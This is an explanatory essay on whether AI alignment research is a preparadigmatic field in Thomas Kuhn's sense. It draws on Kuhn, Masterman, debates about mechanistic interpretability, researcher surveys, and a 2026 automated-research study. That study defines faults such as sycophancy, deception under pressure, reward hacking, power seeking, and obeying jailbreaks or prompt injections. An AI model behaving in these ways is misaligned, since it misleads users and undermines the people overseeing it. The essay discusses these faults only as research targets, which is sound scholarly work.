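# Whether AI alignment is a preparadigmatic field, and which fields it can be compared with

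## What Kuhn meant by a field without a paradigm, and why it matters for comparison

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people who supervise them. Its methods vary. Researchers in agent foundations study what agency, goals and optimisation are, mostly through mathematical and conceptual work. Others train models on human judgements and look for ways to supervise models on tasks whose results people cannot easily check. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Others test trained models for dangerous abilities and deception, or design safeguards that should hold even when a model works against its operators. In the 2000s and early 2010s, most alignment work was conceptual. A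 small number of people reasoned about machines that did not exist, because no system of the time was general enough to experiment on. Deep learning, especially large language models, gave researchers such systems, and much of the field now consists of experiments on trained models.

Many alignment researchers call their field preparadigmatic, a term from Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist turned historian of science. They usually mean that rival schools still disagree about basic concepts, methods and what would count as a result. Others reply that experimental safety work on deep-learning models already has shared problems and methods. The question matters to people who plan or fund research because they want to know how many different approaches a field should keep going at once, and most of the evidence on that comes from established sciences. If alignment is at a different stage, that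 evidence may not carry over, and the right advice could even be the opposite.

### Exemplars and rival schools

Kuhn arrived at the idea of a paradigm by comparing fields. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) traces it to the year he spent among social scientists at the Center for Advanced Studies in the Behavioral Sciences in 1958–59. Kuhn had trained as a natural scientist, and he was surprised by how often the social scientists openly disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. He doubted that physicists or chemists had firmer answers to such questions, yet they rarely argued about them. He concluded that they shared a stock of past achievements that everyone in their community recognised and worked from, and he called these achievements paradigms. In Kuhn's account, then, members of a field with a paradigm rarely argue about its foundations because they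 don't need to in order to work, and the lack of argument doesn't prove that the foundations are right.

Kuhn later reported that a sympathetic reader had found at least twenty-two uses of "paradigm" in his book, and he reduced them to two. In the broad sense, a paradigm is all the concepts, methods, standards and model solutions that a research community shares and works from. In the narrow sense, which he called an exemplar, it is a concrete past achievement that members of a field learn from and imitate when they solve new problems.

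Exemplars teach scientists how to apply a theory as well as illustrating it. Physics students often report that they have read a chapter and understood it perfectly but cannot do the problems at the end. The trouble goes away when they see that a problem is like one they have already solved. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one incline gains just enough speed to reach the same height on a second incline of any slope, and he learned to see a pendulum as the same case. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid swinging body as a set of Galileo's pendulums tied together. Daniel Bernoulli treated water running out of a tank as though it were Huygens's pendulum, which gave him the speed of the jet. The same law applies to all three problems, but its wording would have been almost useless to someone who did not know them. Scientists can also agree that an achievement is exemplary while disagreeing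 about what makes it so. Disagreements over the definition of "agent" or "goal" therefore do not by themselves settle whether alignment has a paradigm. That also depends on whether there is a solved problem that people in the field copy.

In "The Route to Normal Science", the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn says an achievement becomes a paradigm when it is novel enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Before that, schools compete. His first example is the study of light, which had no generally accepted theory before the end of the seventeenth century. One school thought light was particles given off by bodies, another thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third explained it by an interaction between the medium and something the eye sends out.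 Each school concentrated on the optical effects it could explain best, and either patched its theory to cope with the others or left them for later. Since a writer on optics could take no common belief for granted, he had to rebuild the subject from the beginning, and he wrote as much in response to the other schools as about nature. Kuhn insisted that these people were scientists and that Newton drew on contributions from all their schools, but he still called the net result of their work "something less than science".

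A field without a paradigm also has trouble collecting facts. All of them seem equally relevant, so investigators gather whatever is easiest to find. The natural histories of heat that Francis Bacon and his followers compiled in the seventeenth century listed heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which was long too complex for any theory to explain.

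Kuhn thought this pattern was typical of the sciences, and his most detailed example was the study of electricity before Benjamin Franklin. But he made an exception for fields such as biochemistry, which arose when specialties that were already mature divided and recombined. Part of alignment grew out of machine learning and took over its ways of training models and comparing results, so that part may never have gone through a stage like early optics. Kuhn also thought that specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum usually come with a field's first single paradigm, except in medicine, technology and law, which exist to meet a social need outside themselves. Alignment also exists to meet such a need, so its conferences and fellowships are weak evidence of field maturity, meaning how far a field has settled its concepts, methods and standards.

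### Normal science and the two tests for a puzzle

Once a community accepts a paradigm, most of its members turn to what Kuhn called normal science, research that solves problems within the paradigm without reopening its foundations. There is a great deal of this work to do, because a new paradigm has solved few of the problems it is expected to solve. Newton's *Principia* implied that the gravitational force between two unit masses at unit distance is the same everywhere in the universe. Newton did not need to know the size of that force, and a century passed before anyone built an apparatus that could measure it. Physicists have been improving the measurement ever since. Few would have tried without a theory that defined the quantity and guaranteed a stable answer.

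Kuhn called the problems of normal science puzzles, and he meant the comparison with jigsaws and crosswords seriously. He gave two tests for a puzzle.

The first condition is that a puzzle must have an assured solution. If someone draws jigsaw pieces at random from two different boxes, the pieces probably will not fit together. Failing to assemble them therefore shows nothing about the solver's skill, and the jigsaw is not a puzzle in the ordinary sense. A problem's importance does not make it a puzzle either. Kuhn's examples of pressing problems that are often not puzzles were a cure for cancer and the design of a lasting peace, since neither may have a solution. The assurance comes from the paradigm, which gives scientists, as long as they take it for granted, a way of choosing problems that they can assume to be soluble. An outsider applying the test therefore does not need to know whether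 a solution exists, only whether the community has shared grounds for expecting one.

There must also be rules that limit which solutions are acceptable and how people may reach them. A child who scatters jigsaw pieces on a table may make a picture, possibly a better one than the picture on the box, but has not solved the puzzle. A solution must use every piece, plain side down, interlocked without forcing and with no holes left. Laboratory rules are less tidy but just as binding. Someone who builds an instrument to measure wavelengths of light cannot stop when it assigns a number to each spectral line. The builder must use established optical theory to show that these numbers are the wavelengths in the theory, or colleagues may conclude that the instrument has measured nothing. Theorists work under similar limits. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, the predicted motion of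 the point where the Moon comes closest to the Earth was half of what astronomers observed. A few people proposed changing the inverse-square law at short distances. That would have replaced the old puzzle with a new one, and most physicists declined to do it. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the law.

Whether an alignment problem counts as a puzzle depends on its size. Making a machine safe when it is more capable than its makers resembles curing cancer, in that it is urgent and has no guaranteed solution. But cancer researchers spend their days on smaller questions, many of which easily pass both tests, and the same could be true of alignment researchers. Kuhn also warned that a paradigm can insulate a community from socially important problems that its members cannot put in the form of a puzzle. He thought this was acceptable in most sciences,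 because it allowed rapid progress and he considered such problems a distraction. It would be more serious in alignment, where researchers could work on well-formed puzzles related to the main problem without making progress on the problem itself, which the field exists to solve.

Kuhn's account also suggests that how researchers respond to failure is a sign of whether their field has a paradigm, and observers can look for it without hindsight. In a field with a paradigm, when a scientist fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the theory. Without an accepted paradigm, a failure is more likely to start an argument about whether the question made sense.

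### Anomaly and crisis

No paradigm fits nature completely. Every field in normal science has anomalies, results that contradict its expectations, and its members usually set them aside for later, as astronomers did with the Moon's motion. An anomaly can become urgent if it contradicts a basic generalisation, blocks an application that people need, as errors in astronomy blocked calendar reform before Copernicus, or remains unsolved for too long. The ablest people in the field then turn to it and produce differing partial solutions, until practitioners can no longer agree on what their paradigm is. In the months before Werner Heisenberg's new quantum mechanics, Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that physics was so confused he wished he had been a film comedian. Such a crisis can end in three ways. The old methods may solve the problem after all, scientists may leave it for a later generation,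 or a new candidate for paradigm may appear and start a fight over whether to accept it.

A field in crisis is much like a preparadigmatic one in that its rules are loose and people argue about fundamentals. Kuhn distinguished the two by the area of disagreement, which is smaller and more clearly defined in a crisis. So disagreement alone does not show whether a field has yet to find a paradigm or is losing one. Kuhn later added that a crisis can start outside a community, when a new instrument or law from one specialty unsettles another. The effect of large language models on the older, conceptual alignment work fits this description only if that work already had a paradigm.

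### Kuhn's revision and Masterman's three conditions

Even in 1962, Kuhn called his line between preparadigmatic and later periods "much too schematic", because something much like a paradigm guides each of the early schools. By his 1969 postscript to the second edition, he no longer thought that a field matures when it acquires its first paradigm. He held that all scientific communities have paradigms in the broad sense, including the competing early schools, and that the kind of paradigm changes as a field matures. A mature paradigm identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and guarantees that a really able practitioner will succeed. On this revised view, "preparadigmatic" is a misleading word for the condition that alignment researchers complain of, though it is still used. The word also makes it too easy to reply that alignment already has paradigms because interpretability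 researchers or agent-foundations researchers share favourite results, texts and habits of thought, which shows only that they form a school.

In the postscript, Kuhn stressed that a paradigm belongs to a group of practitioners and only indirectly to a subject matter, so studying a paradigm starts with finding the group. He expected such groups to number perhaps a hundred people, sometimes far fewer. How much a group has to agree on depends on what it does. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century all used the laws of combining weights, which had become widely accepted through John Dalton's atomic theory, but they still disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. Alignment is a subject that may well contain several groups in Kuhn's sense, and two of them could dispute what intelligence or agency is without affecting the daily work of either.

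Margaret Masterman, of the Cambridge Language Research Unit, had made a related point in her chapter of *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, the 1970 collection edited by Lakatos and Musgrave. She took normal science more seriously than most of Kuhn's philosophical readers did, and complained that his account of the early period conflated three conditions that ought to be kept apart.

In non-paradigm science, people have only begun to think about some aspect of the world. They collect easily available facts, argue continually over fundamentals and make no progress, and their work is hard to tell from philosophy. Multiple-paradigm science has too many paradigms. Researchers in each subfield do real normal science with their own technique, and the subfield can become technically quite advanced. But each subfield is plainly narrower than the subject people set out to understand, and the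 techniques imply such conflicting definitions that the argument over fundamentals continues. Individual subfields progress, but the field as a whole does not advance in the long run. Masterman thought the psychological, social and information sciences of her day were in this state, and that it would end only when someone found a deeper, though cruder, paradigm that absorbed the others or made them collapse. Her third condition, dual-paradigm science, is the crisis before a revolution, when two paradigms compete for dominance.

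Masterman's first category, a field with no paradigm, is hard to reconcile with Kuhn's postscript. If every early school has a paradigm, as the postscript says, such a field must be very rare. Much of the conflict comes from the two senses of the word. Masterman used "paradigm" only for a concrete device with which people can solve puzzles. The old schools of optics, each with its own metaphysics and favourite effects, may have had no paradigm in that sense, though they had several in Kuhn's broad sense.

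There are therefore three possibilities for alignment, although the usual dispute considers only two. The field may have no puzzle-solving paradigm anywhere, it may have several that each work for their own subfield but share no foundation, or an older and a newer paradigm may be competing for the whole field. Under the second possibility, both sides of the dispute could be right, because people who say that experimental safety work has shared problems and methods are describing part of the field, whereas those who call alignment preparadigmatic usually mean the field as a whole.

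Masterman warned that while events are under way, nobody can reliably tell a new line of research within a divided field from the start of a new science, because the difference shows only later, when several lines have converged or failed to. She also warned of what she called premature normal science, in which scientists follow a fashion and imitate one another without checking that the technique they copy gives any real insight into the subject. She saw this throughout the newer sciences, particularly where computers could make the work seem efficient when it was not. From outside, such work looks like normal science, with shared methods and steady output, so shared methods in alignment cannot by themselves settle whether the field is preparadigmatic.

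### Two opposed inferences about variety

A comparator field is another field whose history or data people use to draw conclusions about alignment research. Optics before Newton is one when somebody cites it to argue that alignment still needs a figure like Newton. A diversity lesson is a finding or recommendation about how varied a field's approaches, teams or funding should be. Kuhn gave an example in the postscript. Scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency but apply them differently, and he suggested that this is useful, because science would stop if everyone treated every anomaly as a crisis, and there would be few or no revolutions if nobody ever did. Differences in individual judgement may be how a community spreads its risks. Kuhn drew this lesson from communities that already had a great deal in common, and it may not hold for a community that does not.

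Two opposite conclusions could be drawn from this. The first is that a field without agreed concepts needs more variety than a mature one. A mature field can reasonably concentrate its effort, because its paradigm gives it grounds to expect that the problems it has chosen can be solved. A field without such grounds is relying on a guess if it backs a single school. Kuhn's history gives this some support. Newton drew on all the schools of optics. The Leyden jar, the first device for storing charge, came out of the work of a school of electricians whose theory could barely account for the known facts of attraction and repulsion. A planner who funded only the theory with the best overall fit might well have dropped that school's theory. Masterman's fashion-followers are also a reason for caution about early agreement. But the main cases are all fields that eventually found a paradigm, which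 leaves out any fields where the schools multiplied and nothing came of it. Kuhn himself found it surprising that early divergences ever largely disappear.

The rival inference is that such a field already has plenty of variety but lacks common standards. It comes from a talk, later known as "The Essential Tension", that Kuhn gave in 1959 at a University of Utah conference on identifying scientific talent. The psychologists there were praising divergent thinking, the freedom to go off in different directions. Kindi recounts in *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition* that Kuhn answered that scientific creativity depends equally on convergent thinking, and that the tension between the two is essential. On this view, thinking in a preparadigmatic field is entirely divergent. Its members restate their first principles to one another instead of doing the precise and laborious work that people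 undertake only when they are confident of being on the right track. Kuhn liked Bacon's remark that "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." If that is right, alignment research would gain little from another school and a lot from an agreed way of telling success from failure.

It is unclear how far Kuhn's 1959 talk can guide a field in the 2020s. *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024), a chapter that revisits the talk, argues that its assumptions held for individuals working within isolated disciplines. Much alignment research is done by teams and draws on computer science, mathematics and philosophy. A team can include both a cautious member and a reckless one, so the tension Kuhn described no longer has to exist within one person.

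Kuhn wrote that scientists acquire theory, methods and standards together, "usually in an inextricable mixture". Schools that disagree about what counts as a problem or a solution therefore argue past each other, each showing that it meets its own criteria and that its opponents do not. If standards come only as part of a paradigm, a field cannot adopt them first and develop the paradigm later. A committee that drew up a common test for alignment research would most likely take it from the school whose problems were easiest to measure.

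The two inferences are compatible in principle. A field could pursue many approaches and judge them all by one measure, which is roughly what Kuhn described when he argued that scientists spread risk by sharing values but judging differently. But with limited money and people, the field has to choose whether to start another line of work next or build a test that researchers in the existing lines would all accept. That choice depends on whether the existing schools cover different possibilities or mostly repeat one argument in different vocabularies, and on whether they could all accept any test before one of them has won.

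## What alignment researchers say about the state of their field

Alignment researchers' own statements are the easiest evidence to find about the state of their field. They are hard to combine, because people who call the field preparadigmatic often do not have Kuhn's account in mind. One member of the team that runs LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, admitted not knowing what others meant by the word and thought most of them had not read Kuhn. Some seem to mean that researchers lack common concepts. Others mean that researchers cannot agree on which work is good, or that no existing approach addresses the most important part of the problem. A field could easily have one of these difficulties without the others.

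### The case for the label

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, compared alignment with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A complexity theorist rarely needs to know who wrote a new paper, because it usually contains one of a few familiar kinds of result, such as a new algorithm, a proof that no algorithm can do better than a certain limit, or a proof that a problem is among the hardest in its class. Complexity theorists learn in their basic training what each kind is worth and how it fits the field's aim of defining complexity classes and telling them apart. Shimi found that his best guide to a new piece of alignment research was the author's name and a few keywords, which usually placed it in a school attached to one person or laboratory.

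Others could test this version of the claim by giving anonymised alignment papers to readers from different schools and seeing whether they agreed on what each paper had contributed. Shimi offered only his own experience as a reader, and he was describing the Alignment Forum, which carries a lot of conceptual work. Machine-learning papers on alignment often report a new training method or a new test for models, contributions that most researchers in that area would recognise at once.

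But Shimi did not want alignment to adopt a single paradigm. One way to do so would be to organise the field around an abstraction such as agency, in the hope that fully understanding it would make alignment easy. He objected that a field's first paradigm rarely suits the questions that later seem fundamental, and that replacing it takes decades at best. Another way would be to fix what "AIs" and "well-behaved" mean in the instruction "make AIs well-behaved", and then solve the resulting problem. He thought it was too early for that, and preferred to let several definitions coexist as long as authors said which they were using. When readers asked who was pressing for a single paradigm, Shimi answered that he had met the view only in private conversation, so published statements leave out some of the opinions held in the field.

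Researchers in agent foundations call their own field preparadigmatic. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a statement by Dovetail, a research group in that area, defines the term much as Kuhn would, but adds that researchers agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm. Dovetail therefore describes many of its research problems as finding definitions, or as "deconfusion". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early conceptual work on alignment, also used the word "deconfusion". According to *What just happened?*, Nate Soares of MIRI explained in 2015 that this research looked for what people still couldn't solve even if the challenge were far simpler.

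If Dovetail is right that researchers agree on the problems, agent foundations is better off than early optics, where each school concentrated on different effects. But finding a definition of agency is not yet a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, because researchers with competing definitions can't show that either one fails until they agree on what a definition must do, such as which systems it has to count as agents. Calling the field preparadigmatic also suits the people who do this work, since if the field lacks concepts, finding definitions is the obvious next job and experiments can look hasty. The description may still be accurate, but it would be stronger evidence if it came from someone without that stake.

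One commenter who accepted the label reached the harsher conclusion that outsiders are right to give alignment little credence. The commenter imagined a line from chemistry before atomic theory to mathematics, and put alignment well towards the chemistry end, with reinforcement learning and supervised learning closer to mathematics. The commenter thought that more than 80 per cent of alignment's output would almost certainly be discarded, and that even this might be a good result for such a field. The figure was a guess, and discarded work can still be useful, as the early schools of optics were to Newton. Still, anyone who excuses the field's lack of results by calling it preparadigmatic also gives machine-learning engineers a reason not to read its work.

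### Sharkey's argument that interpretability has a paradigm

The most detailed argument on the other side is about one subfield, mechanistic interpretability. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher at the company Goodfire, claims that the subfield has never been without a paradigm, in Kuhn's broad sense of the word. He warns that his argument is vague in places and partly subjective.

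He begins by saying that interpretability inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience, which models how brains process information, and connectionism, which explains thought by networks of simple units. Researchers in both fields held that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, that several representations can be added together in the same neurons, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones. Interpretability researchers also use similar methods. To find out what an artificial neuron does, they collect the inputs that excite it most, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with cells in the visual system in 1959. They switch off parts of a network to see what changes, as neuroscientists do when they burn or cool parts of a brain. The standard for a publishable result carried over too. In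 2005 neuroscientists reported a neuron in a human brain that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported one in an artificial network that responded to Donald Trump.

Within this inherited paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes smaller ones that he calls waves. The first lasted from about 2012 to 2021. Some machine-learning researchers doubted that deep networks contained any structure people could understand, so finding and documenting some was a contribution in itself. Then many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This was an anomaly because it was unclear what such a neuron represented. Neuroscientists had already known of this as "mixed selectivity", perhaps since 1998, and Sharkey finds it curious that interpretability researchers had not adopted the idea along with the others they inherited.

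The second wave began in 2022 with the paper *Toy Models of Superposition*. It studied the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that single neurons have to help represent several features. If so, researchers should look for features in patterns of activity across many neurons. To do this, they adopted sparse dictionary learning, a method neuroscientists had used in the 1990s. It rewrites a network's activity as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. The method had smaller anomalies of its own, including shrinkage, in which it underestimates how strongly features are active. Several groups soon published remedies for shrinkage.

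Sharkey thinks a crisis began around 2025. Researchers still had no satisfactory definition of a feature. They could not explain why features are arranged geometrically as they are, or say what it means for one representation to span several layers of a network, and their partial solutions contradicted one another. Attempts to use the learned features for practical tasks had mixed results, and he singles out one disappointing study as finally bringing on the crisis. Robert Wiblin's interview with Neel Nanda, another prominent interpretability researcher, also describes sparse autoencoders, the usual form of the method, as the field's biggest bet and says they fell short of early expectations.

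Sharkey suggests that a third wave might grow out of parameter decomposition. This method splits a network's weights, rather than its activity, into components that each do one job, so that researchers can remove the components a given input does not use without changing the output. A feature is then any property of an input that activates one of these components. Sharkey says this is not yet a third wave, but his own team is developing the method, and a diagnosis of crisis strengthens the case for a new one.

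He also concedes that interpretability, seen as a branch of machine learning, "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic", because its researchers have had to fight other parts of machine learning for recognition and are still establishing agreed facts, concepts and practices there. He says it is fairly subjective whether interpretability belongs to machine learning or to computational neuroscience, and he prefers computational neuroscience partly because of his own route into the field.

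### Whether the argument survives Kuhn's postscript

A reader with a background in neuroscience doubted that interpretability had inherited its ideas and methods from that field. The reader argued that the shared ideas date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI were much less separate, so crediting them to neuroscience is a stretch. Some of the shared methods are common to all science, since almost every experimenter increases or decreases something to see what happens. The reader concluded that if interpretability must take its paradigm from an existing field other than machine learning, computational neuroscience is the best choice, but that this is a low bar. Another reader asked why Sharkey had left out the older research on explaining machine-learning models. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives some of that history. Researchers on language processing were already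 interpreting neural models when a separate community formed under the name "mechanistic", and the word now has four uses, some technical and some that only identify a community.

Kuhn's postscript raises a more serious difficulty. By its standard, the inheritance Sharkey lists shows that interpretability researchers form a school, which hardly anyone denies, but not that they have a mature paradigm. The postscript also makes the choice of parent field less subjective than Sharkey suggests, because in it Kuhn tells historians to start from a group of people. In the discussion below his post, Sharkey remarks that surprisingly few neuroscientists have started studying large artificial networks. The researchers he describes mostly argue with other machine-learning researchers and seek recognition from them. By Sharkey's own concession, this makes the label "preparadigmatic" defensible.

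The history of polysemantic neurons is also evidence against inheritance. People who train within a paradigm learn its standard results, so researchers trained in computational neuroscience would have known about mixed selectivity. Interpretability researchers seem instead to have borrowed ideas when they needed them.

Sharkey's case is stronger if it rests on what researchers did with the ideas rather than where the ideas came from. Shrinkage was close to a puzzle in Kuhn's sense. Researchers agreed that sparse dictionary learning produced estimates that were too low, had reason to expect that a better method would correct them, and could tell whether a remedy worked. The missing definition of a feature does not by itself defeat the case, since Kuhn's chemists managed without agreeing about atoms. But the chemists had combining weights that both sides could use, whereas the features that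 sparse dictionary learning finds depend on how long a list the researcher chooses. A short list misses some features and a long one splits others, so two people can follow the method correctly and find different features in the same network.

Two other replies were about the purpose of the word "preparadigmatic". TsviBT asked what else to call a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter. Daniel Tan, who had already written *mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024), suggested saying just that. TsviBT wanted a proper term and offered "pre-good-relevant-paradigm", arguing that fields in this condition have enough in common to affect how people should do research in them. This claim differs from Kuhn's, because a field could be doing smooth and productive normal science and still deserve the label. Sharkey cannot refute it by listing shared methods, because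 TsviBT's complaint is that those methods miss what matters. To decide whether a field deserves the label, one has to know which parts of the problem matter, and the schools disagree about that.

Adam Shai, who agreed with Sharkey that neuroscience lacks the right framework, asked what a typical researcher should do differently depending on whether interpretability is preparadigmatic. Sharkey was not sure the answer much affected what researchers should do. He said he might once have told colleagues to read more computational neuroscience, but that it would not have saved them a huge amount of time. He is probably right about researchers choosing their next experiment. The question matters more to someone deciding how many approaches to fund, but that person mainly needs to know whether researchers in the subfield would agree on what evidence shows that an approach has failed, and they cannot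 learn this from the label "preparadigmatic".

Other writing from 2025 suggests that interpretability researchers were still working this out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review Apollo Research compiled from the views of its many authors, says the methods need conceptual as well as practical improvement. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes defining the subfield by the kind of explanation it should seek, which must be causal and falsifiable, among other things. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that philosophers should be permanent partners in clarifying the subfield's concepts. Several of them work in philosophy departments, so they have an obvious reason to think this. Kuhn, and Sharkey after him, treat a turn to philosophy as a symptom of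 crisis. But it is equally typical of a field that has not had a paradigm yet, so these papers fit both Sharkey's account and his opponents'.

### What the surveys measured

Essays about the state of the field come from people who feel strongly enough to write them. Surveys can also reach less outspoken researchers, but the two most relevant surveys have selection problems too.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for AE Studio, a company which has its own alignment programme. Respondents generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. They were most hopeful about model evaluations and interpretability, and least hopeful about theoretical work. They predicted this ranking accurately when asked what the community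 as a whole believed.

That last result does not establish consensus, because people in a divided field may also know which school is largest, and members of small schools may know it best. The same respondents misjudged their colleagues' views on other matters. They expected most of their colleagues to think that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of task, would arrive within five years, but most did not think so.

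The answer about poor coverage suggests that researchers want more variety in the field. However, AE Studio pursues neglected approaches, and *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the longer write-up, uses the result to argue for them. The write-up discloses this interest. It also reports complaints in the written answers about a lack of consensus on research strategy and a lack of objective measures of impact, but a language model summarised those answers and the AE Studio team chose what to highlight.

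AE Studio found almost all its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Most were under 30, and only about 40 per cent had been in the field for two years or more. AE Studio recruited in the same way for a parallel survey of effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. That survey's headline finding was that effective altruists rate AI risk below both global health and animal welfare. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* disputed this, citing much larger samples of that community that put global poverty only slightly ahead of AI risk, and animal welfare well behind. Nobody has checked the alignment survey in the same way, but there is no reason to suppose that its sample was more representative.

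For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers, starting with researchers who were first authors on papers the team had picked as good examples of 105 research areas in AI reliability and security. That category includes alignment but also topics such as data centre security. Only 53 replied, between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the areas they knew and rated, on five-point scales, how far solving each area's core problems would reduce the risk of severe harm and whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

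The spread of the ratings is more useful here than the ranking. The five areas with the least disagreement all concerned evaluation, monitoring or detection. Sixteen people rated work on detecting hidden or previously unmeasured abilities in models, and the variance of their ratings, averaged over the two questions, was 0.29, so nearly all of them were within a point of one another. For the analysis of features and circuits, the central activity of mechanistic interpretability, the variance was 2.56, the second highest in the survey. An even spread over the five possible answers would have given a variance of about 2, so respondents were split between high and low ratings. Yet they largely agreed on the value of validating interpretability methods and putting them to use (variance 0.44). That would make sense if interpretability researchers agree that they need to find out whether their tools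 work but disagree about whether the present tools do.

Only six or seven people rated features and circuits, so one or two more replies could change the results. The survey may overstate agreement about the other areas, since it invited people because they had published on a topic and then asked them to rate topics they knew. Its wording also puts slow conceptual research at a disadvantage, because such research seldom shows measurable progress in two years. People can also agree that an area deserves $10 million without agreeing on any of its findings so far.

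Respondents to both surveys viewed evaluation favorably and theory unfavorably. The surveys differ on interpretability. Respondents had high hopes for it in 2024, but those surveyed the following winter were split over its central technique. The crisis Sharkey describes would explain the change, but so would the differences in samples and questions.

### Statements from 2026

Writers in 2026 still use "paradigm" loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sorts mechanistic interpretability into three "complementary paradigms", including explaining networks after training and designing networks that people can understand from the start. One laboratory could pursue both at once, whereas Kuhn's paradigms compete for a field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes a "dominant paradigm" in how alignment papers treat human values, based on a close reading of 94 papers.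 The study began with four highly cited papers selected as canonical, most of them about training models on human feedback, so it assumed much of the dominance it describes. The choice is still informative because these papers could plausibly be the field's exemplars.

Some writers now assume that researchers can measure alignment. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures, including how well they comply with a written specification of their behaviour, but that the improvement is too slow for the rising stakes. These claims rest on its author's intuitions. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares the person-years that alignment needs with those that went into steam engines and the Apollo programme, and guesses that the field is 10 to 20 per cent done. Such an estimate assumes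 some idea of what the finished work would look like.

Others think researchers have yet to agree on this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes enforceable rules for the field, such as registering studies in advance and keeping claims in proportion to the evidence. It builds on a series of essays in which Nora Ammann asks what counts as evidence in alignment research and how to measure progress. Rules like these would help whichever school is right, but they mostly govern how carefully people work and report. A researcher could follow all of them while studying something that another school considers irrelevant.

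In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) identify at least three concepts of alignment in the machine-learning literature, each with its own research programme. They argue that work which promotes alignment under one concept can hinder it under another, and they trace this conflict to different views about what might go wrong and what AI ought to do. They also ask researchers to distinguish alignment as an ideal from the "alignment proxies" that experiments measure. If they are right, schools of alignment research differ in more than terminology, and a common test would favour some of them over others.

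Much of the disagreement is about how far results from present models carry over to much more capable ones. At one extreme, some researchers may think that methods that align today's systems will keep working as systems improve, in which case alignment can progress like any experimental science. At the other extreme, some may think that success today is no evidence of how a system that could outwit its supervisors would behave, and that people may not get a second attempt with such a system. Most researchers are probably somewhere in between. Two researchers can therefore accept the same experimental results and still disagree about whether they are progress on alignment.

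## What safety experiments on AI models show about shared problems and standards

People who say that alignment has moved past the preparadigmatic stage can point to a research routine much like what Kuhn called normal science. Researchers identify a way in which models misbehave, such as flattering users or lying under pressure. They build a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring them, and others compete to improve the score with methods that anyone can reproduce. When a method fails, researchers conclude that the method was poor and rarely dispute whether lying is a problem.

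The same routine could be what Masterman called premature normal science, in which people share a technique that gives them no real insight. Telling which it is requires looking at particular experiments and asking whether researchers agreed on the problem, whether they could measure success, and whether success on that measure would settle anything about alignment. Kuhn's tests for a puzzle cover only the first two questions, and an experiment can easily pass both tests but provide little evidence about how a more capable model would behave.

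### Ten failures with a score

The strongest evidence for puzzles in alignment comes from a study in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that would correct ten faults in small open models. Four concern truthfulness: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception (stating under pressure what the model knows to be false), hallucination (making claims that a supplied source does not support) and concealing uncertainty. Two more are complying with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) and obeying prompt injections (instructions that someone has hidden in the data the model is processing). The other four are power seeking, social bias, privacy violation and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for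 the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

Each fault had between three and five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

On each benchmark, 0 is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score, which means the fault is entirely gone. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve on the untrained model in even one benchmark scored zero overall. A method was also disqualified if it clearly lowered the model's results on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours and read one another's results. Each method had about half an hour of training on a single processor.

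The agents raised the score on all ten faults. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark for each fault, which the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues picked for further testing kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly kept it under Petri, a tool that probes a model through long adversarial conversations. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. On deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary, *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, but on sycophancy they closed about 23 and 29 per cent in runs that served as a comparison for other tests.

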